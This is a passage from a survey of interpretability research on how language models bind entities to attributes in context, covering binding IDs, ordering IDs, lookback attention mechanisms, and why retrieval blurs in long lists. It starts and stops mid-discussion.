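The same holds for entities. Feng and Steinhardt estimated $\Delta_A(1)$ from 500 samples by subtracting the average activation at first-listed countries from the average at second-listed ones. They drew the countries at random, so the difference should contain little information about any particular country.

### Three tests

The main tests used texts with two pairs and LLaMA-30b, a model of about 30 billion parameters from Meta's first Llama generation.

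Factorizability means that an experimenter can replace the content at one position without disturbing the pairing. Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations at the first country in one text with those from the first country in another. When asked about Alice, the model then favoured the capital of the new country, and its answer about Bob stayed the same. Copying a person's activations had the corresponding effect. When they copied both the person and the country, the model paired the new person with the new country and, when asked about Alice, gave roughly equal probabilities to all the candidate cities. If the link had depended on Alice's name inside the vector at "France", a country taken from a text about other people would not have been linked to her. The token after each name also carried binding information, so they treated the two tokens as a unit.

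The test of position independence relies on rotary position encoding, in which each attention head rotates its queries and keys by an angle that depends on token position before comparing them. An experimenter can therefore change a vector's apparent position without changing the vector. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the positions of Alice and Bob until the two had swapped places. If the model paired people with countries by token position, its answers should have swapped too, but the probabilities barely changed. Shifting the countries had a small, gradual effect, making a country in a later position a more likely answer whichever person the question named. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias rather than as binding, and suggest that it arises because rotary encoding weakens attention to distant tokens. Their accuracy measure corrects for it by subtracting each answer's median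 log probability across questions before comparing the answers.

Mean interventions test the labels most directly. Adding $\Delta_A(1)$ to the activations at "France" and subtracting it from those at "Thailand" should swap the two countries' labels without changing their content. Alice's label then matches Thailand's, and Bob's matches France's. Swapping the people's labels as well restores the original pairs. The table gives accuracy measured against the original text.

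| Question about | No edit | Countries' labels exchanged | People's labels exchanged | Both exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| First person, random vectors | | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Second person, random vectors | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The measure compares only the two attributes in the text, so a model that had lost the labels would score about 0.5. A score near zero means the model consistently chose the other person's city. The recovery in the last column is even harder to explain as damage, because two harmful edits would not normally cancel out.

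The model also uses the edited bindings in further reasoning. In a harder task, LLaMA-65b had to find a person's country, recall its capital and then look up which colour the person living in that city likes. It answered 73 per cent of questions correctly for one person and 79 per cent for the other. Exchanging labels on one side cut accuracy to between 24 and 28 per cent, and exchanging them on both sides restored it to 71 and 77 per cent. The same edits worked almost perfectly when each statement linked three things, as in "Carol from Italy likes arts".

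Within the Pythia and LLaMA families, the edits became more effective as the models grew. The mechanism also develops in models trained from scratch on artificial tasks if the training data are diverse enough, according to Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*

### The space of labels

A model might have a fixed stock of labels, or it might accept any vector from some region as a label. To find out, Feng and Steinhardt took texts with two pairs and first removed the difference between the labels, which brought LLaMA-13b down to chance. They then added a new candidate label to each pair. Each candidate was a mixture of two difference vectors that they had estimated from texts with three pairs:

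$$h_A=\eta\,\Delta_A(1)+\nu\,\Delta_A(2),\qquad h_E=\eta\,\Delta_E(1)+\nu\,\Delta_E(2)$$

Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent when the two candidates lay close together but was consistently high when they lay far apart, even for mixtures with negative coefficients or outside the triangle formed by the three original labels. Labels therefore occupy a continuous subspace, and accuracy depends on the distance between them. Such a subspace could become crowded as the number of pairs grows.

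Feng and Steinhardt suggested that certain attention heads compare labels, and that the attention score measures the distance between them. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), Lee, Belinkov and colleagues isolated low-dimensional subspaces for binding in the queries and keys of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B.

### Labels from other tasks

If the labels are general, those from one kind of text should work in another. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on texts about capitals, each with three pairs, by replacing the differences between labels with differences estimated from other tasks. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.33.

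| Source of the label differences | Typical wording | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals, the task itself | Alice lives in the capital city of France. | 0.88 |
| Parallel lists | Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively. | 0.87 |
| Foods | Alice likes eating the apple. | 0.80 |
| Shapes | The square is green. | 0.71 |
| Biographies | A name, then a description of the person | 0.47 |
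| Random vectors | | 0.31 |
| Zero vectors | | 0.30 |

The parallel lists matter most here because all the people come before all the countries, yet the labels transfer almost without loss. In the capitals task, a person and a country always share a sentence, so a label could just mark the sentence. The shapes task reverses the usual order within a pair, since the question names a colour and asks for the shape, which comes first in the text. Results are worst for the biographies, perhaps because each description runs over many tokens and no single position holds the attribute.

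These texts still all list their items in a fixed order, so a label that means "second" would transfer just as well as an abstract one.

### An exception: direct binding

Feng and Steinhardt also found a task where the model doesn't use labels. It was a multiple-choice task that listed the options first, so the model had to link each letter to its option before it received the question. One text listed "C: Negative" and then "A: Positive", while another listed "A: Negative" and then "C: Positive". LLaMA-30b could not do the task, but Tulu-13b, a model trained further to follow instructions, could.

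They copied activations from one text into the other, starting from the end of each line. Copying only the activations for the last part of the word "Negative" or "Positive" and the whitespace after it almost completely switched the model's answers to the other text's lettering. Those tokens are identical in the two texts, and "Negative" is the first option in both, so the vectors would have been identical too if they held only the option's content plus a label or an index of its place in the list. The vector at the end of the option must therefore contain the letter itself, which they call direct binding. This is possible because the letter comes before the option, so attention can copy it forward.

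Models don't always use direct binding to answer multiple-choice questions. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied the ordinary format, a question followed by four options, in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They trained probes to identify the winning option, then reassigned the letters while keeping the options in order. Just after the last option, the probes could still find the winner's place in the list but not its new letter. Near the answer, they could find the new letter but not the place. This suggests that the model picks a place first and attaches the letter later. The two studies differed in both models and format, so it isn't clear which difference explains the switch from direct binding.

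### The ordering ID

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, argue instead that the label represents the item's place in the order of mention, which they call the ordering ID. Their texts put seven objects in seven lettered boxes, as in "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and end with a prompt such as "Box Z contains the".

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which vectors vary most. Applied to the vectors at the box's letter in the final prompts of 1,000 texts, it revealed one direction along which the boxes lined up in order of mention, whichever letters they had. This pattern appeared in the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, most clearly in layer 8.

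To test whether the model uses this direction, they edited the vector for the first-mentioned box:

$$x^{*}=x+\alpha B^{\top}(Bx+\beta v)$$

Here *B* projects the vector *x* onto the subspace, *v* is the size of one step along the ordering direction, *β* is the number of steps, and *α* scales the edit. For Llama 2 7B they set *v* to 2.5 and *α* to 3. In a text where Box Z held the coffee, each additional step should have moved the answer to the next object in the list.

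| Steps | Object at that place | Llama 2's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | stone | stone |
| 2 | map | map |
| 3 | coat | map |
| 4 | string | string |
| 5 | watch | watch |
| 6 | meat | meat |

In two further examples from the same task, the model again gave the expected object for five of the six steps. These examples were selected, but averages over many texts show the same pattern. Each object's score peaked at roughly the number of steps that matched its place in the list, and after three steps the most common answer was the object three places down. The researchers chose the step size for each model, so success at the first step alone would be weak evidence. The stronger evidence is that further steps of the same size reach objects further down the list, because an edit that merely broke the binding would not produce an orderly sequence.

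The direction could still represent token position, which normally increases with order of mention. Dai and colleagues tested this in three ways. They repeated pairs early in the text so that boxes with different places in the order had the same token position, and the boxes still lined up by order. They put varying amounts of filler words at the start, and the coordinate showed almost no correlation with the amount. Finally, they inserted a run of interjections ("ah, ah") after the first pair. One step along the direction still led the model to the second object, whereas a fixed shift in token position would have led it to an interjection.

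### Whether the two accounts differ

The ordering ID is compatible with position independence, the finding that the answers survived when Alice and Bob exchanged token positions. The rotation changes only how far away a vector seems when a head compares it with a query. If an earlier layer has already written "second person" into Bob's vector, that mark moves with the vector.

The experiments behind binding IDs depend on the order of the pairs. If the model chose new arbitrary labels for each text, the average label of all second pairs would equal the average label of all first pairs, and $\Delta_A(1)$ would be close to zero. Since the estimated difference reliably swaps answers in new texts, second pairs must receive much the same label each time. Factorizability also supports this, because a first country from one text fitted the first person in another.

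Attention also runs only from later tokens to earlier ones, so Alice's label can depend only on the text up to "Alice", and "France" comes after that. The label doesn't depend on her name either. In texts this uniform, the obvious remaining source is that she is the first person mentioned.

The two accounts leave open how "France" gets its label. It could inherit the label of the person it is paired with, or get its own as the first country mentioned. In an ordinary list, both give the same result. Distinguishing them requires a text that mentions the countries in a different order from the people who live there, as in "Alice and Bob live in different countries. The second of them lives in France and the first lives in Thailand." Here "France" carries the label for pair 1 if it inherits Bob's label, and the label for pair 0 if countries are counted separately.

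The test would copy the activations at both country names from this text into the plain text "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand." The model should then place Alice in Thailand if labels are inherited, or keep her in France if the counts are separate. The test requires a model that answers the crossed text correctly, since otherwise there is no correct binding to transfer.

Neither team ran this experiment, and no later study appears to have run it on the tokens that carry the labels. Feng and Steinhardt's parallel lists separate people from countries but keep both in the same order. Dai and colleagues came closer with texts in which seven objects shared two to five boxes. Along the ordering direction, objects lay nearer to their own box than to an arbitrary box, which could mean that an object and its box share a label. But later objects always went into later boxes, so separate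 counts of objects and boxes would produce a similar pattern.

Another of their results supports separate counts. When the text mentioned objects and boxes without saying that one was in the other, their positions along the ordering direction were still strongly correlated. The model seems to track order whether or not there is anything to bind, so a match in order alone can't represent the relation. However, this evidence comes from the words of the final prompt, whereas Feng and Steinhardt exchanged labels at the original mentions.

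Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, also tested how a question selects a fact. Zhou measured how the vector at the prompt's last token changed when the question switched from one fact to another, and averaged this change over many texts. Adding the average change to the vector for a question about the first fact in a new list should make the model answer with, for example, the second. In lists of four facts, this produced the intended answer in 84 per cent of cases in Qwen2.5 7B, 54 per cent in Gemma 3 4B and 36 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. Random vectors of the same length almost never did. When Zhou added filler to separate the order of the facts from their token distance, the answers followed order more often than distance in all three models, by 72, 59 and 28 percentage points.

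Zhou then used facts with two subjects. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person but belongs to the second fact. In every model, the vector for a question about such a person was closer to the average for her fact's position than to the average for her name's position in at least 96 per cent of cases. Edits based on the order of facts gave the intended answer in 65, 34 and 12 per cent of cases, and edits based on the order of names never did. The index in the question's vector therefore follows the order of facts rather than names, which rules out the simplest version of the ordering ID, where every name advances the count. This doesn't show how the pear gets its label, because the pear is both the second food and part of the second fact, and because Zhou edited only the question's vector, not the labels on the facts.

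Later work has mostly described binding in terms of order. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) assigns ordering IDs to characters, objects and states in stories, and *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) adds a second index for the relation. Most of the evidence comes from short lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) points out that the clearest results for retrieval by order involve only two or three groups of items, and that in earlier studies with seven groups, order alone predicted the models' behaviour poorly.

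## How attention heads retrieve a bound item

An ordering ID on the word "beer" is useful only if attention heads can locate it from a later token. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, by Nikhil Prakash and co-authors, describes how they do this through a pattern called the lookback. The team studied it mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

### Pointer, address and payload

A lookback begins with a reference at one token, for example the ordering ID that marks Bob as a story's first character. Attention copies this reference to two later tokens. One copy, the address, is stored at the earlier of these tokens with content that the model may use again, called the payload. The other copy, the pointer, is stored at the later one, where the payload will be used. An attention head there computes its query from the pointer and the earlier token's key from the address. When the query and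 key match, the head attends mostly to the earlier token and brings the payload forward through its value path. The pointer and the address need not be exact copies, as long as their dot product is high after the head's query and key matrices transform them.

The team suggests that training might produce this arrangement because a model processes a story before it receives the question, so it can't work out every possible answer in advance. It can instead store an address with each fact and build a pointer when a question arrives.

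Lookbacks resemble a simpler circuit, the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Suppose a text contains "green square" and later "green" again. One head copies the identity of each token to the next token, so "square" carries a copy of "green". The induction head matches the second "green" to that copy and predicts "square". The copy works like an address, but the query comes from the second "green" itself. In a lookback, the address and the pointer are both copies of information from another token. That information can be as abstract as "first character", and the items it links can be several words apart.

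### Bob's beer and Carla's coffee

The researchers built CausalToM, a dataset of very short stories about two characters. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. Each story comes with a question about a character's belief, such as "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" The researchers instruct the model that characters know only about what they did or saw, and that it should answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about the container. The stories draw on lists of 103 names, 21 objects and 23 contents (which the researchers call "states").

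On their account, the model answers the question about Bob's bottle in five steps:

1. It gives ordering IDs to the items of each kind. Bob is character 1 and Carla is character 2, the bottle and the cup are objects 1 and 2, and beer and coffee are states 1 and 2.
2. At "beer", attention brings in the ordering IDs of Bob and the bottle. The vector there now holds the address (character 1, object 1) beside beer's own ordering ID, state 1. The vector at "coffee" holds (character 2, object 2) beside state 2.
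3. The words "Bob" and "bottle" in the question pick up the same ordering IDs as in the story and pass them to the final token, the colon after "Answer". They form the pointer (character 1, object 1).
4. In the binding lookback, the pointer matches the address at "beer", and the head fetches the payload, state 1. The final token now has the drink's place in the order, but not the drink.
5. In the answer lookback, state 1 serves as a new pointer. It matches the copy of state 1 at "beer", and this time the payload is the word itself.

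A question about what Bob believes the cup contains would produce the pointer (character 1, object 2), which matches only half of each address, so the correct answer is "unknown". The team's pseudocode has branches only for the two full matches, so the account doesn't explain how the model gets from a half-match to "unknown".

### Testing the account

The researchers wrote the account out as an algorithm and checked whether the model reacts to patches as the algorithm would. Each test uses an original story *o* and a counterfactual story *c*. In the algorithm, they replace one variable *A*, such as a pointer, with its value from *c* and note the resulting answer. In the language model, they patch the vector *h* that supposedly holds this variable. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of the *N* story pairs for which the model and the algorithm then give the same answer:

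$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\text{model}_{\,h\leftarrow h(c_n)}(o_n)=\text{algorithm}_{\,A\leftarrow A(c_n)}(o_n)\Big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't. A score of 1 means that swapping the vector had the predicted effect in every case. The strength of this evidence depends on the stories, because a pair can't distinguish between two hypotheses that predict the same answer for it. Each experiment used 80 pairs.

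To test the answer lookback, the researchers chose pairs of stories for which the hypotheses predict different words. In the story above, the answer to a question about Carla's cup is "coffee". The counterfactual mentions Carla and the cup first and has new drinks, so the answer to the same question is "tea". The researchers copied the vector at the final colon from the counterfactual run into the original run, one layer at a time. The model would then answer "tea" if the vector carried the word itself, but "beer", the first drink in the original story, if the vector carried only a pointer to the first drink.

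Llama consistently answered "beer" when the researchers patched any layer from 34 to 52. After layer 56 it answered "tea" in all 80 cases.

"Beer" isn't the answer in either run, and the counterfactual story doesn't mention it. The copied vector therefore can't have contained the word, and must have changed which word a later step retrieved from the original story. Damage to the model alone would be unlikely to produce the same wrong answer so consistently. The pointer could still encode the drink's token position rather than its order, because the stories share a template and the first drink has nearly the same position in each. Order is the better guess, given the filler tests by Dai and colleagues, which separated the two in a smaller Llama model.

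Similar patches located the other parts of the account:

| Information | Token that holds it | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering IDs of characters and objects | Their names in the story | 20–34 |
| Address, with the drink's ordering ID | The drink | 33–38 |
| Pointer to the drink | The final colon | 34–52 |
| The drink itself | The final colon | After 56 |

To find the address, the researchers used a counterfactual, the same story with its two sentences in the opposite order. They then replaced each drink's vector in the original story with the same drink's vector from the counterfactual. In the early layers this changed nothing, as expected if the vector held only the word, such as "beer". In layers 33 to 38, the model switched to the other drink, as expected if each drink's vector now carried the other sentence's address.

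The account doesn't explain why this effect was strongest in such a narrow range of layers. The answer lookback reads the drinks again between layers 52 and 56, so patching them after layer 38 should still redirect it.

A further experiment tested whether the model copies one reference to two places. The researchers changed the vectors at the names and containers so that Bob and the bottle counted as second. When they held the drinks' vectors fixed, the model answered with the other drink, because the pointer had changed and the addresses had not. When they let the drinks' vectors update as well, the model mostly did not switch its answer, because the pointer and the address had changed together and still matched. These results are good evidence that the model duplicates the reference, since the edit's effect depended on whether it could reach both copies.

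For the answer lookback, the effects also held when the researchers replaced only a small subspace of the vector. They trained a mask to select the relevant directions and built a projection *W* from them. The patched vector was then

$$h_{\text{new}}=W h_c+(I-W)\,h_o$$

where $h_c$ comes from the counterfactual run and $h_o$ from the original. Everything outside the chosen subspace stays as it was.

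### From boxes to individual heads

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) had already found part of this pattern in a smaller model, Llama-7B. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, they gave the model statements about the contents of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F", followed by "Box F contains the". Because each statement names the object before the box, the model can't answer by continuing an earlier phrase, as an induction head would.

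The researchers traced which heads pass the relevant information to which others, and found 72 heads in four groups. Structure Reader heads at the first mention of the queried box gather information about that part of the list. Position Detector heads at the box's label in the question use this information to encode the object's position, and Position Transmitter heads carry the position to the final token. Value Fetcher heads at the final token use the position in their queries, attend to "apple" and copy the word.

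When the outputs of all attention heads except these 72 were replaced with their averages, the model still answered 66 per cent of questions correctly, the same as when it was intact. Guessing would give 14 per cent. The same heads reproduced 88 to 97 per cent of the accuracy of three fine-tuned versions of the model.

The evidence that these heads pass on a position also came from an answer that neither run gives without patching. In a shortened example, the question in the original run is about the first of three boxes, which holds a document. The question in a second run is about the third box in a different list, which holds a computer. Patching the position heads from the second run into the original should make the model answer "cross", the third object in the original list. Prakash and colleagues found this effect in the Position Detector and Position Transmitter heads, while the Value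 Fetcher heads mainly carried the object itself. The team notes on the project page of *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* that this last step resembles the answer lookback.

Fine-tuning on arithmetic raised accuracy on the box task from 66 to 82 per cent. Copying the Value Fetcher heads' outputs from a fine-tuned model into the original one recovered the full gain. The training had therefore improved a retrieval step that already existed.

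The lookback experiments provide less evidence about heads, because they patched the residual stream. The team found that the query matrices of heads in later layers align with the pointer's subspace, but this is only a correlation. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, patched queries, keys and values separately in Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes both images and text. Each image was a strip of panels with a shape and a letter in each, and the model had to answer questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?"

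In their main comparison, the original question asked about a star and the other run asked about a heart in a different image. The researchers patched a few heads at the word for the shape, with these results:

| Part patched from the other run | Letter the model then gave, always from the original image | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | The letter in the heart | 81.0% |
| Keys | The letter in the panel where the other image has its star | 83.1% |
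| Queries and keys | The letter in the panel where the other image has its heart | 95.0% |
| Values | The letter in the star, as before | 95.4% |

The queries carry the request, the keys carry the layout of the image, and together they select a panel. The values have little effect because the heads pass on only the panel's location, which is the same in both images. Other heads then relay this location to the final colon, where it acts as a pointer in layers 23 to 29. From layer 30 on, the colon holds the letter. Blocking sixteen of the relay heads from attending to the text changed the model's answer in 92.2 per cent of cases, compared with 0.2 per cent when random heads from the same layers were blocked.

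This is the clearest evidence that attention heads first locate a position and then retrieve the information stored there. It doesn't show that the model copies a reference, because the model can match the word for the shape directly to the panel.

### When one character can see another

Some CausalToM stories include a sentence stating that Bob can observe Carla's actions, which changes the correct answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" from "unknown" to "coffee". Prakash and co-authors propose that the model handles this change with a third lookback, the visibility lookback. The model creates a visibility ID at that sentence. One copy of the ID stays there as an address, and another goes to the later tokens as a pointer, which the model uses to retrieve information about the observed character.

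To test this, the team patched vectors between stories in which Bob can see Carla and stories in which he cannot. Replacing the vectors of the visibility sentence changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and replacing those of the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. From layer 24 to 31, the answer changed only when the team replaced both sets. The team attributes this to a single patch replacing only the pointer or only the address, so that the two no longer match.

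However, gradual copying between layers 24 and 31 would leave the same gap, because each place would have only part of the information in the middle of that range. It is also uncertain what the payload is. When the researchers blocked attention between sentences, the results suggested that the payload is the observed character's ordering ID, but the researchers describe this as speculation.

A model needs this step only when it has to infer a belief. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) compared beliefs that the text states outright, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue", with beliefs that depend on whom a character saw painting the cup. Changing who was visible flipped the inferred belief in 99 per cent of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, but adding a sentence about visibility never changed a stated belief. Steele and colleagues attribute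 the inferred beliefs to a lookback, but they changed only the text, so their test doesn't locate one inside the model.

Steele and colleagues also studied texts in which Anna believes the cup is blue but it is really red. Just before the model answered, they replaced a small part of its final vector with the same part from a text about someone's belief involving a different object and colour. A question that would have produced "red" then always produced "blue", never the other text's colour. The replaced part therefore selects between belief and reality without containing a colour. It may correspond to a lookback pointer, but they note that confirming this would require a test on queries and keys.

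### Other models and open questions

Prakash and co-authors repeated their whole-vector experiments in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and found the same mechanism. They also tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama on BigToM, an existing set of more natural stories about beliefs. The pointer acted in layers 33 to 51 and the answer after layer 59, close to the CausalToM results. But the subspaces differed, so a subspace found with one kind of story may not work for another. They call the BigToM results preliminary because BigToM's stories allow fewer controlled changes.

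In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) used stories with two candidate locations. In one, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves before Bob moves it to Juniper Lane. The researchers took the average difference between Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's vectors for outdated and up-to-date beliefs and added it at the final token. Heads in layers 42 to 46 then attended more to the old location, and subtracting the difference shifted their attention to the current one. Resetting these heads' queries moved the model's answer back towards the original, so the signal works at least partly through the queries. The researchers also caution that, with only two locations, a true pointer is hard to distinguish from a simple bias towards one of them.

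Tests with three candidates reduce this doubt. Prakash and co-authors found the binding and answer lookbacks in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for stories with three characters, objects and drinks. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2-VL-7B on images of three coloured squares. When they patched in the final token's activations from a second image at layers 20 to 22, the model gave the colour at the matching place in the original image. When they patched layers 23 to 27, it gave the second image's answer. Unlike in text, most of the information about order comes from the image encoder. David Bau of Northeastern University co-authored this study, both studies led by Prakash and the one on strips of panels, so these papers are not fully independent evidence for pointers.

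Almost all of the evidence also comes from short, templated inputs. The contents of the containers never change in CausalToM or in the seven-box lists, so neither tests how a model replaces an old binding. The lookback experiments show how retrieval works when it succeeds, because they used only cases that the model answered correctly, in models that scored above 80 per cent both with and without statements about visibility. They excluded Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 72 per cent without such statements and 31 per cent with them. Even the three models they included did not consistently solve the visibility questions when there were three characters.

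## Why retrieval blurs as the number of items grows

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested retrieval by order on lists of up to twenty groups and found that it is reliable only near the ends of a list. In the middle, a model's record of which group the question concerns becomes imprecise, and the model also draws on two other kinds of information.

### Three routes to one answer

Suppose a model reads "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and then "What does Tim love?" Each person and the thing they love form a group. Just before the model produces its answer, the vector at the last token could lead to "tea" in three ways. With the positional mechanism, the vector holds the position of Tim's group, which is fourth, and later layers fetch the item in that group. With the lexical mechanism, the vector holds the queried word, "Tim", and later layers fetch the item bound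 to it. With the reflexive mechanism, an earlier step has already looked up "tea", and the vector holds a pointer to "tea" itself.

All three mechanisms give the same answer here, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a second text to separate them: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", followed by "What does Ann love?" They ran the model on this text and copied the vector at the last token into the run on the first text. Because Ann's group comes second in the second text and her item is pie, each mechanism now leads to a different item in the first text.

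| Mechanism | What the copied vector holds | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Second group | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | Pointer to "pie" | pie |
| No effect of the patch | | tea |

"Pie" is also the correct answer in the second run, so the copied vector might contain the word rather than a pointer to it. To check, the researchers replaced "pie" in the second text with "cod", which the first text doesn't mention. A copied word would make the model answer "cod", while a pointer would match nothing in the first text. Patching the same layer as before didn't produce "cod". Patching the next layer did, so the model can name an item that its text lacks. The vector at the earlier layer therefore holds a pointer.

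### Why the reflexive pointer is necessary

The reflexive mechanism is needed when a question gives the second item of a pair and asks for the first. In "What does Tim love?", the answer, "tea", comes after "Tim" in the list, so attention can copy "Tim" forward to "tea", and the "Tim" in the question can match that copy. In "Who loves tea?", the answer, "Tim", comes before "tea". Information travels only forward through the text, so the vector at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, and the "tea" in the question has nothing there to match.

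The model works around this in two steps. When it reads the list, it stores a pointer back to "Tim" in the vector at "tea". When it reads the question, it copies that pointer to the second "tea" and then to the last token, where it uses the pointer to retrieve "Tim".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this route in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, by blocking attention. When the answer came first in its group, they stopped the queried word from attending to its earlier occurrence and to the token after that. Doing this in layers 8 to 12 alone cut accuracy to 6 per cent. When the answer came second, they stopped the queried word from attending to any item in the list, in every layer, and accuracy stayed at 90 per cent. Questions whose answer comes first in its group therefore need an extra retrieval.

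### What happens in a list of twenty

The patching experiment covered nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine were tested on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians, their instruments and the music they played. Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B were tested on all ten tasks, which included laboratory experiments, sports events and Python dictionaries. The same pattern appeared in every model and task tested, though most of the models were tested on only two tasks.

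In tests with twenty groups, when the copied vector indicated the first or last group, Gemma 2 2B gave the item at that place in the list. For groups in the middle, the positional mechanism accounted for only about 20 per cent of the model's answers. For the rest, the reflexive mechanism dominated when the answer came first in its group of three, the lexical mechanism dominated when it came third, and both contributed when it came second.

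Some answers matched none of the three predictions. They clustered around the group that the copied vector indicated, so a vector for the tenth group might produce the item from the ninth or the twelfth. The model could still locate the group approximately but could not single it out.

The blur grew as the researchers increased the number of groups from three to twenty. More groups also make a longer text, so they padded the shorter lists with filler until every text was as long as a list of twenty. The results barely changed, so the number of groups matters more than the number of tokens. Probes on the items' own vectors could easily pick out the first and last groups, but the vectors of the middle groups overlapped, and overlapped more in longer lists. Feng and Steinhardt had found that a model confuses two pairs when their labels lie close together, and a long list seems to crowd the labels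 in this way.

A model can still answer correctly when the position is blurred. The patch makes the three mechanisms point to different items, whereas in ordinary text they all point to the same one. When the researchers made the positional mechanism point to the same item as the stronger of the other two, Gemma 2 2B consistently answered with that item. In their attention-blocking experiments on boxes, it answered 98 per cent of the questions correctly without any intervention.

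### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tried to predict the model's answers by adding the three mechanisms together. The item in group *i* receives the score

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of exactly one group, by a weight that depends on where that group is. The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so it also raises the neighbours. In a list of *n* groups, the width of the curve is

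$$\sigma(i_P)=\alpha\Big(\frac{i_P}{n}\Big)^2+\beta\,\frac{i_P}{n}+\gamma$$

with α, β and γ fitted to the data, as are the weights.

The width determines how strongly the positional term favours the indicated group over its neighbours. With an illustrative positional weight of 10 and a width of 0.5 groups, the indicated group scores 6.9 more than its neighbour, which a softmax turns into odds of about 1,000 to 1. With a width of 3 groups, the difference falls to 0.07 and the odds to 1.07 to 1, so a modest lexical or reflexive term is enough to determine the answer.

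To fit the formula, the researchers patched Gemma 2 2B on the musicians task 150 times for each of the 8,000 possible combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, and averaged the resulting probabilities. They compared the formula's predictions with the model's using Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap.

| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Second | Third |
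|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, but with an exact position | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Blurred position alone | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position alone | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal odds for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula scores 0.95 on average, compared with 0.44 for exact position alone. This comparison makes the older view look worse than it is, because a formula that puts all its probability on one group scores below one that gives every group equal probability. Blurring the position, with no other mechanism added, raises the average to 0.76, while adding the other two mechanisms to an exact position raises it to 0.85. Both changes are needed to reach 0.95, though their contributions partly overlap. The formula also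 predicts averages over many texts, which is easier than predicting a single answer.

### Filler text and the middle of long documents

Real documents rarely list facts back to back, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler between the groups, drawn from 1,000 sentences such as "this logic is easy to follow" that introduce nothing to keep track of. In Gemma 2 2B, the mixture of mechanisms stayed much the same as the text grew to ten times its length. With still more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and more answers matched the position or one near it. At 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group, but remained stronger for the second half.

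The researchers suggest that this could explain why language models answer less accurately when the relevant fact is in the middle of a long input, the "lost in the middle" effect that Nelson Liu and co-authors reported in 2023. If the lexical mechanism fades while the position is blurred, the model cannot reliably retrieve the middle items. The explanation is plausible, but the padding results come from one small model and show what it does after a patch, not how often it fails on an ordinary document. The match is also inexact, because the loss covered most of the first half rather than the middle.

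The effect also varies between models. In *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, researchers at Google found no trace of it in Gemini 2.5 Flash on simple factual questions, even with documents close to the model's maximum input length. Such questions usually have one relevant fact with nothing similar nearby, so they require little binding. In *Lost in the Evidence?*, Parapar (2026) repeated earlier tests on newer models and found that using a small set of topics can hide or exaggerate the effect of order. In systems that search for documents and pass them to a model, the effect also depended strongly on the model and the quality of the search.

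### How many pairs a model can hold

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured where recall gives out. They gave models a list of entities, each with a one-word task, and asked for the task of one entity chosen at random. The half-recall load, $K_{50}$, is the number of pairs at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its level with a single pair to chance. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, it followed

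$$K_{50}=c\,N^{0.82}$$

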